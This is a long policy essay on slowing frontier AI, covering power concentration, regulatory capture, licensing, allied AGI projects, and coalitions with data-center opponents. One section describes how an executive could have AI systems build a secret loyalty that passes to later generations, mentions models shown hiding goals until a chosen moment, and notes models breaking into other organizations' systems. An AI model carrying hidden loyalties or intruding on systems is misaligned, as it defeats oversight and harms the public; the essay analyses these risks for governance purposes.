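The companies that gain may therefore be cloud providers rather than AI developers. Belfield notes that every frontier AI developer that isn't part of a big cloud company has had to partner with one. When chips are scarce, the cloud companies that own them can charge more and choose which customers to serve, so a ban meant to restrain OpenAI could make it more dependent on Microsoft.

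However, AI companies have generally fought construction bans, which suggests they expect to lose more from them than they gain. Protection from newcomers does little for a company that can't get enough chips for its own next model. Schneier and Sanders also think demand may move toward smaller models that people run on their own computers and phones, which would make owning a giant data center less important. I find the protection argument convincing for a long ban with generous exemptions, but a one-year pause in a single state would hardly change any company's competitive position.

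A government could reduce the problem by reserving some permits for new entrants or limiting how much new compute any one company may add. Either would make the rule harder to write and more open to lobbying.

### When companies help write the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry instead of the public. A single company can also capture a rule by shaping it so that rivals bear most of the cost.

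Schneier and Sanders consider OpenAI and Anthropic "fundamentally on the same side politically", even though donors linked to the two companies paid for opposing campaigns in the New York race between Alex Bores and Micah Lasher. They argue that both companies profit from the idea that their products are so powerful that controlling them is the world's most important problem. Donors linked to OpenAI want AI regulation left to slow federal lawmakers rather than the states. Anthropic wants heavier rules, which suit a company that sells itself as the ethical supplier. Schneier and Sanders regard both positions as more marketing than principle, and they want voters to focus on corporate wealth and power instead.

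David Sacks had made a similar charge against Anthropic, accusing it of scaring people to capture regulators. Amodei replied in October 2025 that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller companies, and had proposed an early version of it, to protect start-ups. Leading the Future, the opposing network, defends a single national standard, arguing that conflicting state laws would slow American companies and help China.

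The exemption is a decent answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but it doesn't answer the claim that strict rules help Anthropic against other large developers, since its customers already see it as the careful one. Schneier and Sanders also don't show that the danger is mostly a sales pitch. By September 2026 both companies had admitted that their own models had broken into other organizations' systems, which they would be unlikely to do as advertising.

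Motives are hard to prove, so it may be more useful to ask whom a proposed rule would slow. Amodei's waiting period would most slow the leading developer, which in November was Anthropic. A rule that made every developer slow down by half would be much better for the leader, because the others would need twice as long to catch up. A rule that required expensive certification before anyone could enter the market would be better still for the leader. A company that wanted to turn a slowdown to its own advantage would presumably ask for one of the last two rules.

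Companies can also capture regulators after a law passes. Frontier AI is hard to understand from outside, so regulators will hire from the companies and depend on them for information. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that when governments gain control over compute, corporations may try to use that control for their own ends. Companies have more to gain from capturing a regulator that hands out scarce chips or training licenses than from capturing one that only collects safety reports.

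A lack of regulation can also serve a company's interests. If the leading developer can speed up its own research with AI, it may prefer no regulation at all. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) notes that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, both complain that a few technology firms already have too much power.

### Licensing and a joint project

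Licensing gives officials the power to forbid training runs, which people often confuse with the power to use AI. A government that owns a frontier model can direct a million copies of it to write propaganda or search for its opponents. One that can only forbid training runs can't do this, though it can still favor one company over another or punish a critic.

Even the power to forbid can be broad. US officials held back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026 without needing approval from a court or legislature.

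Stronger enforcement would add to this power. Belfield would make access to the best chips depend on compliance, and chips could eventually need regular permission to keep working. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that a remote shutdown switch also creates a target for hackers, and that central control of economic resources has often helped governments suppress dissent or led them to make bad decisions. Belfield describes a way to limit this control: a large group of chips could start a training run only after several parties approved it with their own cryptographic keys. If a court, a regulator and an allied government held the keys, no single official could authorize a secret run.

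Belfield's most ambitious proposal is for a partnership of the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies to train frontier models together. It would develop like this:

1. Governments and companies agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of chips.
2. The pilot trains one frontier model.
3. If that succeeds, the partners pay for a larger cluster and another model.
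4. The partnership absorbs the remaining private and national projects.
5. It becomes a place where rival countries can inspect the work.

In the fourth stage, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, so governments would not have to ban private training runs. Private developers could buy older chips, train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. Belfield accepts that the field might shrink "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He admits this could reduce innovation and would need strong oversight from Congress and the courts.

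He defends the project by comparing it with what he considers the realistic alternatives, a private megaproject and a national one. In his judgment, the allied project ranks first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second on security, behind the national project, and last on feasibility. A national project could be very secretive. During the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, officials kept the work from the vice president and Congress.

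Allies would make such secrecy harder, but they would have limited control. Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions, while other members could object or leave. Threatening to leave would be effective while the project still needs Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese factories, but much less so once the United States has a finished AGI on its own soil. An allied project would also exclude most countries. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that asked 272 experts to rate AI risks, called the global south "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in richer countries.

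Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) reaches a more skeptical conclusion. It identifies three ways in which a single project would concentrate power:

- It would have more resources than any competitor, and fewer outside experts would be able to detect and expose its mistakes or abuses.
- It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI.
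- It would probably work more closely with the government, so there would be fewer independent centers of power.

A single project would reduce racing among Western companies, but Forethought thinks that regulation could also reduce it somewhat, and that competition can encourage safety as well as haste. A single project could be easier to protect from theft, but it would also be a more attractive target. China might respond by speeding up its own work. Forethought calls the question very uncertain, but its best guess is that centralizing is "probably net bad", mostly because it would concentrate power.

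Others object to a specifically American project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. *Keep the Future Human* predicts that such a program would provoke a Chinese equivalent and make agreements harder, while hardly speeding up AGI, because companies are already spending as much as they can. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving development to companies would.

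A worldwide project would avoid some of these problems but create another. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that such a project could balance capability and safety work without a race, and that its members could keep restricting it, but also that it might become powerful compared with any one of them. Forethought has discussed another model, Intelsat, the consortium of countries that began building a global satellite network in 1964. Its members voted largely in proportion to their investment, which would presumably give the United States most of the say in an AI version. This might persuade Washington to join, but other countries would have to accept much less influence.

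People who want delay can support a moratorium without supporting any of these projects. But a moratorium would still need some of the same machinery. A government with a chip registry and inspectors in every data center would find it easier to take over development later.

### How a few people could seize power

Forethought's work on coups explains why the number of projects might matter much. Dictators have always needed other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can resign, which makes it hard for a small group to take over a democracy. Very capable AI could remove this obstacle in three ways.

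Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. An AI company might begin by replacing its senior engineers with systems that follow any legal instruction. The chief executive could then have those systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation of AI, which would pass it on to later generations until some were running military robots. A few people could also keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, hack into weapons or design new ones.

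This scenario assumes AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons design, and institutions that trust it with important work. Researchers have built small demonstrations of models that hide a goal until a chosen moment, but nobody has shown that a hidden loyalty could survive several generations of training and testing. Forethought considers the danger significantly higher if only one project develops frontier AI, because no equally capable rival could examine its models. It advises governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, so that no one person controls enough of it to seize power.

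An executive at one of five competing companies could plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, just as a government official could, and might be harder to catch without public oversight. Banning state projects or breaking up companies would therefore remove only some of the risk. In both cases, much depends on whether enough people inside these organizations can still refuse to cooperate.

Slowing the automation of AI research could protect employees' influence over AI companies. In 2023 OpenAI's employees were able to bring back Sam Altman because the company couldn't work without them. Employees could one day use the same power to stop an executive from doing something terrible, but not if AI has taken over their jobs. A limit on using new models for research would keep companies dependent on their staff for longer, even if it delayed AGI by only a few months.

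### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues examine how to preserve this kind of refusal. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to notice a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop or limit an action while there is still time, and those people must be accountable if they fail to act. They think people lose control by giving it away, one delegated task at a time. A developer, investor or government should answer three questions in public:

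- Who inside can refuse, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

They find that at most AI companies, an outsider can ask questions, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. In their comparison, bank supervisors have three advantages over the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. The bank can't cut off a supervisor's pay, the supervisor can escalate from a question to an order, and the order can freeze a product or block a dividend.

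They propose a similar supervisor for each frontier developer. All the developers would pay the supervisors through a common fund. A supervisor could halt any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability level, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. This power could begin as a contract term and later become law.

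This would spread decisions without adding a competitor or giving the government a model. But it might fail in familiar ways. A company that disliked an order could leave the contract or move the work to another country. Supervisors might depend on the company for information, hope to work there one day, or have power and not use it. Switzerland's bank regulator, for example, had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

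The proposal could also concentrate power in the supervisors, especially if one body appointed all of them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit this risk with fast appeals, fixed terms, published overrides and short emergency stops, but they admit that there is no final checker everyone can trust. Their proposal is conceptual, and no frontier developer has tested such a supervisor. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

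### Which rules concentrate control least

The following are rough judgments about what each kind of rule would do compared with leaving developers alone:

| Rule | Effect on the market | Effect inside developers | Effect on state power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure above a high size threshold | Very small | Slightly easier to object if whistleblowers have protection | Slight increase |
| Temporary construction ban | Favors companies with chips or permits | None | Small increase, mostly local |
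| Equal cap on every developer's training runs | Helps smaller developers catch up | None | Large increase if enforcement needs chip tracking |
| Wait before using a new model for research | Slows the leader most | Keeps staff necessary for longer | Moderate increase |
| Official approval of each model | Favors companies with lawyers and connections | None | Large increase |
| Outside supervisor who can stop work | Some burden on smaller developers | More people can refuse | Small if independent of the government |
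| Allied project | Perhaps one developer | Depends on its rules | Very large, shared unequally among allies |
| National project | One developer | Depends on its rules, with little outside scrutiny | The largest |

An equal cap appeals to people who fear both AGI and monopoly because it slows the most capable developer and lets others narrow the gap. But more developers would then be close to the limit, so inspectors would have to watch more of them, and better algorithms would make that harder each year. A government with forty developers near a dangerous threshold might well decide that one would be easier to supervise. So a legislature that wants a cap without a monopoly should decide in advance who may lower the limit, who can appeal, and when the inspectors' powers expire.

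Anyone designing a slowdown also has to decide whether its rules apply to the state. Governments will want to exempt military and intelligence work, but that exemption would let the military take the lead in AI while companies were capped. Rosenbacke and colleagues think defense programs should have to record who approved a system and who could have stopped it. Officials could classify the record's contents but not its existence. This condition would make a slowdown harder to get past a defense ministry, but without it the people who most fear a coup would have good reason to vote against the slowdown.

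## Whether to ally with people who oppose AI for other reasons

A slowdown with all these safeguards would still need votes, and few voters have AGI at the front of their minds. Many more object to AI because it copies artists' work, threatens jobs or brings a noisy building to the edge of town. Someone who wants AGI delayed can join them in several ways, and an argument against one way may not apply to another:

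| Degree of alliance | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing in public | Saying that one also wants delay, for one's own reasons | A safety researcher supports artists who want AI slowed, but not because of their fees |
| Backing a shared bill | Accepting one text, whatever brought its other supporters to it | The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047 in 2024 |
| Funding a group | Paying for whatever the group decides to do next | A donation to artists who are hiring a lobbyist |
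| Adopting its agenda | Campaigning for its aims with its arguments | A safety group campaigns against data centers over water |

A public statement commits a person to very little. Supporters of a bill can read the text before they endorse it, although amendments may change it. Donors have less control over what they support, and anyone who adopts a group's agenda also adopts its mistakes.

### Barnett's case against the neo-Luddites

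The best-known argument against close alliances is Matthew Barnett's *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022). (Peter Barnett, who wrote *The Closing Window*, is a different person.) Digital artists had just staged a mass protest against AI images on ArtStation, a site where they show their work, and a few people were reportedly preparing to hire a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright law. Some of Barnett's friends thought safety advocates should help them in order to slow AI down. He disagreed, for these reasons:

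1. AI development has several inputs, mainly compute, data and algorithms. If a rule blocks one, the others continue.
2. The input that is scarce influences what kind of AI developers build, and some kinds are easier to make safe than others.
3. Neo-Luddites want to protect incomes, so their rules will slow the dangerous parts of AI development only by coincidence.
4. Once a country has adopted a bad set of rules, it may struggle to replace them with better ones.
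5. Safety advocates should therefore not support a rule just because it is better than nothing, unless they will never get another chance.

Barnett did not object to someone saying "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason". When a reader complained that he was condemning collaboration without saying which kind, he gave funding the artists' lobbyist as an example of what he opposed. He also restored the word "slightly" to his title. His argument therefore applies most strongly to funding a group or adopting its agenda, and does not apply to public agreement. Whether it applies to supporting a shared bill depends on the bill's text.

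### What a copyright rule would slow

Barnett's example is a law that lets developers train commercial models only on very permissively licensed works, such as those in the public domain. In the United States that would mostly mean works published at least 95 years ago, so talking to a new chatbot might feel like talking to someone from the 1920s. The likely effects differ a lot from one part of AI development to another:

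| Part of AI development | Likely effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| Training on recent books, articles and websites | Much slower |
| Image, music and video generators | Much slower |
| Practice on mathematics and programming problems that software can check | Little change, once a model can understand the problems |
| Chips and data centers | No direct change |
| Better algorithms | No direct change, though researchers would look harder for ones that need less data |
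| Developers in countries without the rule | No change |
| Safety methods that teach a model to imitate people | Harder, because most examples of human behavior would be very old |

If losing modern text made training a third as effective, and effective compute grew ninefold a year as in the earlier illustration, developers would make up the loss in six months and then progress as fast as before. The delay would be longer if they found no substitute for the text, because their models would keep growing while the supply of text did not. Safety researchers would also lose public data that they can generally get now.

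But a commenter who was happy to be called a Luddite pointed out that the artists only wanted developers to ask permission or pay, as developers already tended to do with music. He had heard no artist call for a ban on collecting ordinary text from the internet.

A duty to pay mainly adds a cost that the largest developers can afford. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, about 2 percent of what it raised on the stock market a year later. The artists' actual demands would probably have harmed safety research less than Barnett feared, but they would also have delayed AGI less than his friends hoped.

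### Replies to Barnett

A commenter called scasper thought Barnett was attacking a position nobody held, since working with neo-Luddites for a specific purpose doesn't require adopting their program or giving them power. He added that image generators do serious harm through fake sexual images of real people, which Barnett's example of artistic style leaves out.

He also argued that almost any rule that makes risky AI harder or less profitable to build will slow it somewhat. Limits on image generators, for example, would hold back research that might later contribute to more dangerous systems, reduce companies' revenue, and set legal precedents for other kinds of AI. The precedent argument seems stronger than the revenue argument, since a developer that loses one product can move its chips to research.

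His most useful objection is that a rule that makes safety research harder can still be good if it makes dangerous research harder by more. Suppose AGI is ten years away and the safety research it requires would take eleven. A rule that adds 20 percent to both times leaves the safety research more than a year late. If the rule instead adds only 5 percent to the safety research, that research finishes about five months before AGI. Barnett would need to show that limits on data hurt safety researchers more than everyone else, and scasper asked him for a concrete story of how that could happen.

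Another commenter warned that a limit on resources can be too strict as well as too loose. In an example with invented numbers, developers who knew the right algorithms could build an unsafe AGI with 10 units of compute and data, but would need 30 to build a safe one because safeguards take more resources. With today's cruder algorithms, they might stumble on an unsafe AGI by brute force at 100 units. A limit of 50 would prevent the brute-force version and still allow the safe one, though a careless developer could omit the safeguards. A limit of 5 would delay AGI. But if the government later raised the limit gradually, developers could build only an unsafe AGI while it was between 10 and 30 units. The commenter considered the overall conclusion uncertain.

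Other readers focused more on politics. One thought safety advocates would never get to choose the rules and would be lucky to take part in negotiations where everyone else wanted something slightly different. Another expected a successful alliance to find and push for common interests rather than accept whatever another group proposes.

Barnett himself made one large exception. If very powerful AI was less than five years away, he thought it would be "desperate, but sensible" to help vaguely friendly groups pass badly designed rules. That exception now covers anyone who expects AGI before the end of 2031. But short timelines also make slow-acting rules useless. A ban on new data centers mainly affects models due about two years later, so someone who expects AGI in 2028 would gain almost nothing from it and needs allies who will support limits on training.

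### Why people oppose data centers

By 2026 opponents of data centers were a much larger group of potential allies than artists were. In August, 75 percent of 2,045 registered voters said they would oppose a data center near their home, up 33 points from a year earlier, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Whether these opponents would also help delay AGI depends partly on why they object.

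Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* asked opponents to explain their opposition in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Masley calculates that 14 to 27 percent mentioned AI itself. The range is wide because Gallup reported general dislike of AI and specific worries about it separately, and the two groups may overlap.

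With 71 percent of American adults opposed to a local data center, roughly 10 to 19 percent would both oppose one and mention AI without prompting. They are a small part of the backlash but far more people than have ever marched against AGI. Many are probably thinking of jobs rather than extinction.

Results differ when people choose from a checklist. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* asked people what they would consider if a company proposed a data center in their community. The most common choice was higher energy or water prices, at 58.8 percent, but 43.7 percent chose job losses from AI or automation. A checklist records worries that people recognize when they see them, as well as the ones that would come to mind first in an open question. These figures include people who would support the data center.

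Masley thinks the backlash is mostly about the data centers themselves. Americans like Amazon and Google, and they don't mind Amazon's warehouses, so they don't seem to be punishing big technology companies. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since about when ChatGPT appeared, while support for data centers has collapsed. He blames years of alarming and often misleading news stories about water and electricity.

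*The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues nearly the reverse. Data centers now poll worse than coal plants, which poison the people around them, so physical harm can't be the main reason people oppose data centers. The article argues that people distrust AI, big technology companies, big money and new construction, and then adopt whatever complaint is available. Correcting the complaint changes few minds because it was never the real objection. In ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*, Seb Wride of the research company Public First (which shares its name with the super PAC network) also sees "growing concern about AI in general".

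In a poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), only 8 percent of opponents knew of a data center near their home. This fits both accounts, since most opponents must be reacting to something other than their own experience, which could be misleading news or a broader distrust of AI.

Whether these people would be reliable allies depends on what would satisfy them. If cheaper electricity and recycled water would win them over, they will leave the alliance as soon as a developer offers both. Masley once cited a survey in which support seemed to rise by 31 points after people learned that a data center would reuse its water. He withdrew the claim when a reader noticed that the figure meant 31 percent of people had become more favorable, perhaps only slightly. So even the best attempt to test whether such offers would win people over is inconclusive.

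### The argument over the Sanders moratorium

Some people who want a treaty against superintelligence oppose Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez's bill to pause data center construction. They expect even a year's freeze to delay AGI by only a few months, and they think it could damage their cause for much longer. Voters may associate AI safety with complaints about data centers' water use that many safety advocates consider wrong. Republicans may dismiss every later proposal to limit compute as left-wing environmentalism in disguise.

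Voters had not divided along those lines by May 2026, two months after the sponsors announced the bill. Heatmap reports these answers from a poll of 4,118 registered voters about a national moratorium:

| Voters | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 66% | 19% |
| Independents | 58% | 21% |
| Republicans | 55% | 28% |

Politicians are more divided. The House version began with nine co-sponsors, all Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* supports a moratorium but criticizes how the sponsors describe it. Their bill refers to redistributing wealth, protecting workers and climate justice, while people in rural counties talk about wells, farmland and who gets to decide. A Republican legislator led a bipartisan moratorium effort in Michigan, and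 the Missouri Farm Bureau wants rural people to control building on farmland. If these people decide that the moratorium is another group's cause, supporters will struggle to reach 60 votes in the Senate that meets in January, where Democrats will hold 56 seats and need four Republican votes.

Masley worries instead that voters may see a ban on data centers as the toughest possible position on AI, and regulation of the models as the soft option that companies prefer. A politician who supports a ban can then claim to have dealt with AI, and voters may think a later bill on frontier training is unnecessary. Masley would reconsider if the backlash led to a national moratorium combined with strict export controls to stop China from catching up.

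New York passed the RAISE Act, which regulates AI models, and later paused permits for large data centers, so a state can have both kinds of restriction. But because the law on models came first, New York's example doesn't show whether a data center ban reduces demand for further regulation. The Sanders bill carries less of that risk than a local ban because its pause would last until Congress passed an AI law, though even a weak law would end it.

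Some on the left also oppose the bill. Holly Buck, a professor of environment and sustainability, calls a moratorium a "terrible idea" in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026). She expects it to concentrate wealth further and push environmental harm to places with weaker protections. She would rather regulate AI as a public utility.

The writer and organizer Astra Taylor answered Buck in a Guardian essay co-written with Saul Levin. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, Taylor explains that she likes the idea of democratic control but thinks people need leverage to get it. People without millions of dollars or access to the president can't do much about a training run, but they can go to a zoning meeting with their neighbors and block a building an AI company needs. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* likewise calls a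 moratorium "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control of AI.

The best argument for joining is that politicians need public support to act, and opponents of data centers already have a constituency. On the safety side, PauseAI reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with the group but felt unable to act without public support. PauseAI wants to build a constituency that cares about human extinction, and says it had $600,000 to work with from its founding in 2023. The environmental group Food & Water Watch first called for a national moratorium on data centers in October 2025, and its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the idea. By June 2026 more than 520 organizations had signed its letter to Congress, according to the group's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

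But leverage is useful to safety advocates only if the people who hold it want what the advocates want. A town can trade its permit for lower taxes, a noise limit or a park, and it has little reason to turn those down and hold out for a treaty on superintelligence. Each town that accepts a deal weakens the alliance, and a rich developer can afford to offer a lot. A national bill that imposes a pause until Congress regulates AI reduces this problem because no single town can end the pause.

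### Where the camps have supported the same bills

Local fights bring very different people together. Messersmith-Glavin, in *Everybody Hates Data Centers*, finds anarchists, union activists, Indigenous organizers and disillusioned Trump supporters on the same side. Support for particular measures has also crossed the usual lines:

| Measure | Unusual combination of supporters | Effect on frontier training |
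|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 in California, 2024 | AI safety advocates and SAG-AFTRA | Safety protocol required before training, but the governor vetoed it |
| Bill to track jobs lost to AI | Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, and Mark Warner, a moderate Democrat | None |
| Bill for a commission on AI and child exploitation, 2024 | Attorneys general of 44 states | None |
| Removal of a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, 2025 | 99 senators | None directly, but states kept the power to restrict training |
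| The Sanders moratorium | Environmental groups, a professors' association and some safety advocates | A delay of months, if it passed and lasted a year |

The measures that both parties support would not directly slow AI training, partly because it is easier to agree on counting lost jobs than on giving up a technology. Defending the states' power to make AI laws may be the best shared cause so far, since every camp can use it for its own purposes.

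Unions will sometimes support a bill about catastrophe, as one did with SB 1047, but they mostly try to limit AI through contracts, as screenwriters and actors did by striking in 2023. The labor writer Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that the head of America's largest union federation probably couldn't clearly state their preferred AI policy. Merchant also said that Sanders's talk of extinction alienates some people on the labor left, who think companies exaggerate what AI can do.

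Construction workers may want the jobs that data centers bring, which a moratorium would take away. The professors' association, the AAUP, supports the Sanders bill and rejects the idea that workers must choose between union jobs and democratic oversight, though its members have less work to lose under a moratorium than electricians do.

Safety advocates and the left have also clashed. In a North Carolina primary, a super PAC led by the safety advocate Brad Carson helped Representative Valerie Foushee, while Sanders endorsed her challenger, Nida Allam. Foushee narrowly won. At a London protest organized by PauseAI and a left-leaning group in February 2026, a programmer worried about extinction found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and too broadly hostile to technology companies. He still thought groups that disagree deeply should be able to cooperate.

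Some religious and nationalist conservatives dislike AI because they see it as an attack on human dignity, the family or their faith. They may gladly support a national ban on AGI, but they are less likely to support a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into American data centers. Safety advocates who think a national ban would be enough can work closely with them, but those who think the world needs a treaty will eventually need other partners.

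The Sanders bill is evidence that allies can influence each other. Most of the state moratorium bills concern local and environmental harm, but Mother Jones (2026) describes the Sanders bill as covering AI safety as a whole. Food & Water Watch advised Sanders's office on the bill, and the group's policy director said the emphasis on AI's wider dangers made sense to him. The environmental group accepted a bill built largely around someone else's concern. Safety organizations have had few chances to repeat this because almost none of the major ones have tried to build coalitions, as *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* complains.

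### Honesty about the allies' claims

Many safety advocates think the most popular complaint about data centers, that they use too much water, is greatly exaggerated. They could repeat it anyway, keep quiet about it, or correct it.

Masley opposes repeating exaggerated claims about AI's water use, for practical as well as moral reasons. Safety advocates already ask people to believe something extraordinary, and those caught exaggerating about water will find it harder to convince people about extinction. False claims also attract supporters who don't check facts and may leave when someone corrects them. And a person who believes that AI is useless and wastes water has no reason to fear that it will become too powerful. Masley adds that he knows of no safety group that spreads these claims.

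One reader of his essay liked this policy but found it hard to show that the policy works. Effective altruists had told the truth about data centers, and people still called them mouthpieces for billionaires. Correcting an ally in public can end the alliance immediately, while the benefits of honesty depend on people remembering years later who was right.

Silence is harder to judge than lying. A person who signs a joint letter that argues mainly from water use has in effect endorsed that argument, even if they never mention water themselves. Supporting a bill honestly is easier, because supporters can publish their own reasons and talk about the local complaints they believe. For example, utilities sometimes pass the cost of new power lines on to all their customers, and Masley counts the air pollution from xAI's turbines in Memphis among the most serious real problems caused by any recent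 data center.

### Violence and radical protest

A movement can also suffer for what its most extreme members do. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone previously associated with StopAI. The group says it is committed to nonviolence, but its name still appeared in the news.

Embarrassing allies can also come from the safety side. Under Barnett's post, a commenter urged safety advocates to work with neo-Luddites. Another reader pointed out that the commenter had written elsewhere about whether destroying society, for instance with a pandemic, might delay AI. The commenter called that "probably a bad idea", but the discussion had already moved from alliances to killing billions of people.

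Experiments on other movements give mixed results about radical protest:

- Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, ran six experiments on causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or damaged property.
- Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people on the animal rights and climate movements. When one group used radical tactics, people supported a moderate group in the same movement more, because it seemed less extreme by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.
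- Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a major motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50 to 53 percent. That study had no control group, so other events that week could have contributed.

These findings are compatible because radical tactics can hurt the people who use them and still help moderates whom the public sees as separate. Someone who funds a radical group, or shares its name and slogans, loses that separation and is more likely to share the blame. None of the studies tested AI protest, and most measured what people said shortly afterward. A lethal attack on an AI company might affect opinion very differently from a blocked road. In 1812 the British government answered the Luddites with troops and the death penalty.

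### When each side is right

The main arguments weigh differently on each degree of alliance. These are rough judgments:

| Argument | Agreeing in public | Backing a shared bill | Funding a group | Adopting its agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its rules restrict the wrong inputs | Hardly applies | Depends on the text | Applies to whatever it supports next | Applies fully |
| Bad rules are hard to replace | Hardly applies | Applies unless the rule expires | Applies | Applies |
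| It makes false claims | Avoidable | Avoidable with a separate statement | The donor pays to spread them | The ally repeats them |
| It belongs to one party | A small cost | Serious if only one party sponsors the bill | Serious | Serious |
| Some members may turn violent | A small cost | A small cost | Serious | Serious |
| It has numbers and local power | A small gain | The largest gain | A gain if the group lacks money | Little gain beyond a shared bill |

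Barnett's side is right if there is still time to pass a better rule and a bad one would make it harder to pass. A permanent law that limits training data is more likely to have that effect than a one-year pause on construction, which expires. Masley is right if voters think a construction ban settles the issue, or if the ban stays local and developers build elsewhere.

Joining makes sense if the shared bill restricts something frontier developers can't easily replace, or if the pause ends only when a law on frontier training passes. It also requires that the allies keep fighting after the data center near them is gone, and that enough Republicans stay in the coalition to pass the bill. If AGI is close, the case for joining is stronger only for rules that take effect quickly.

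Texas may soon be a good place to test whether local groups that oppose data centers would also help slow AGI. Its governor-elect has promised a moratorium on data centers, and a safety group could offer to support it if the pause lasts until the legislature has voted on rules for frontier training. If the local groups agree, they are probably worth working with on AGI as well, and if they refuse, the safety group has lost very little by asking.
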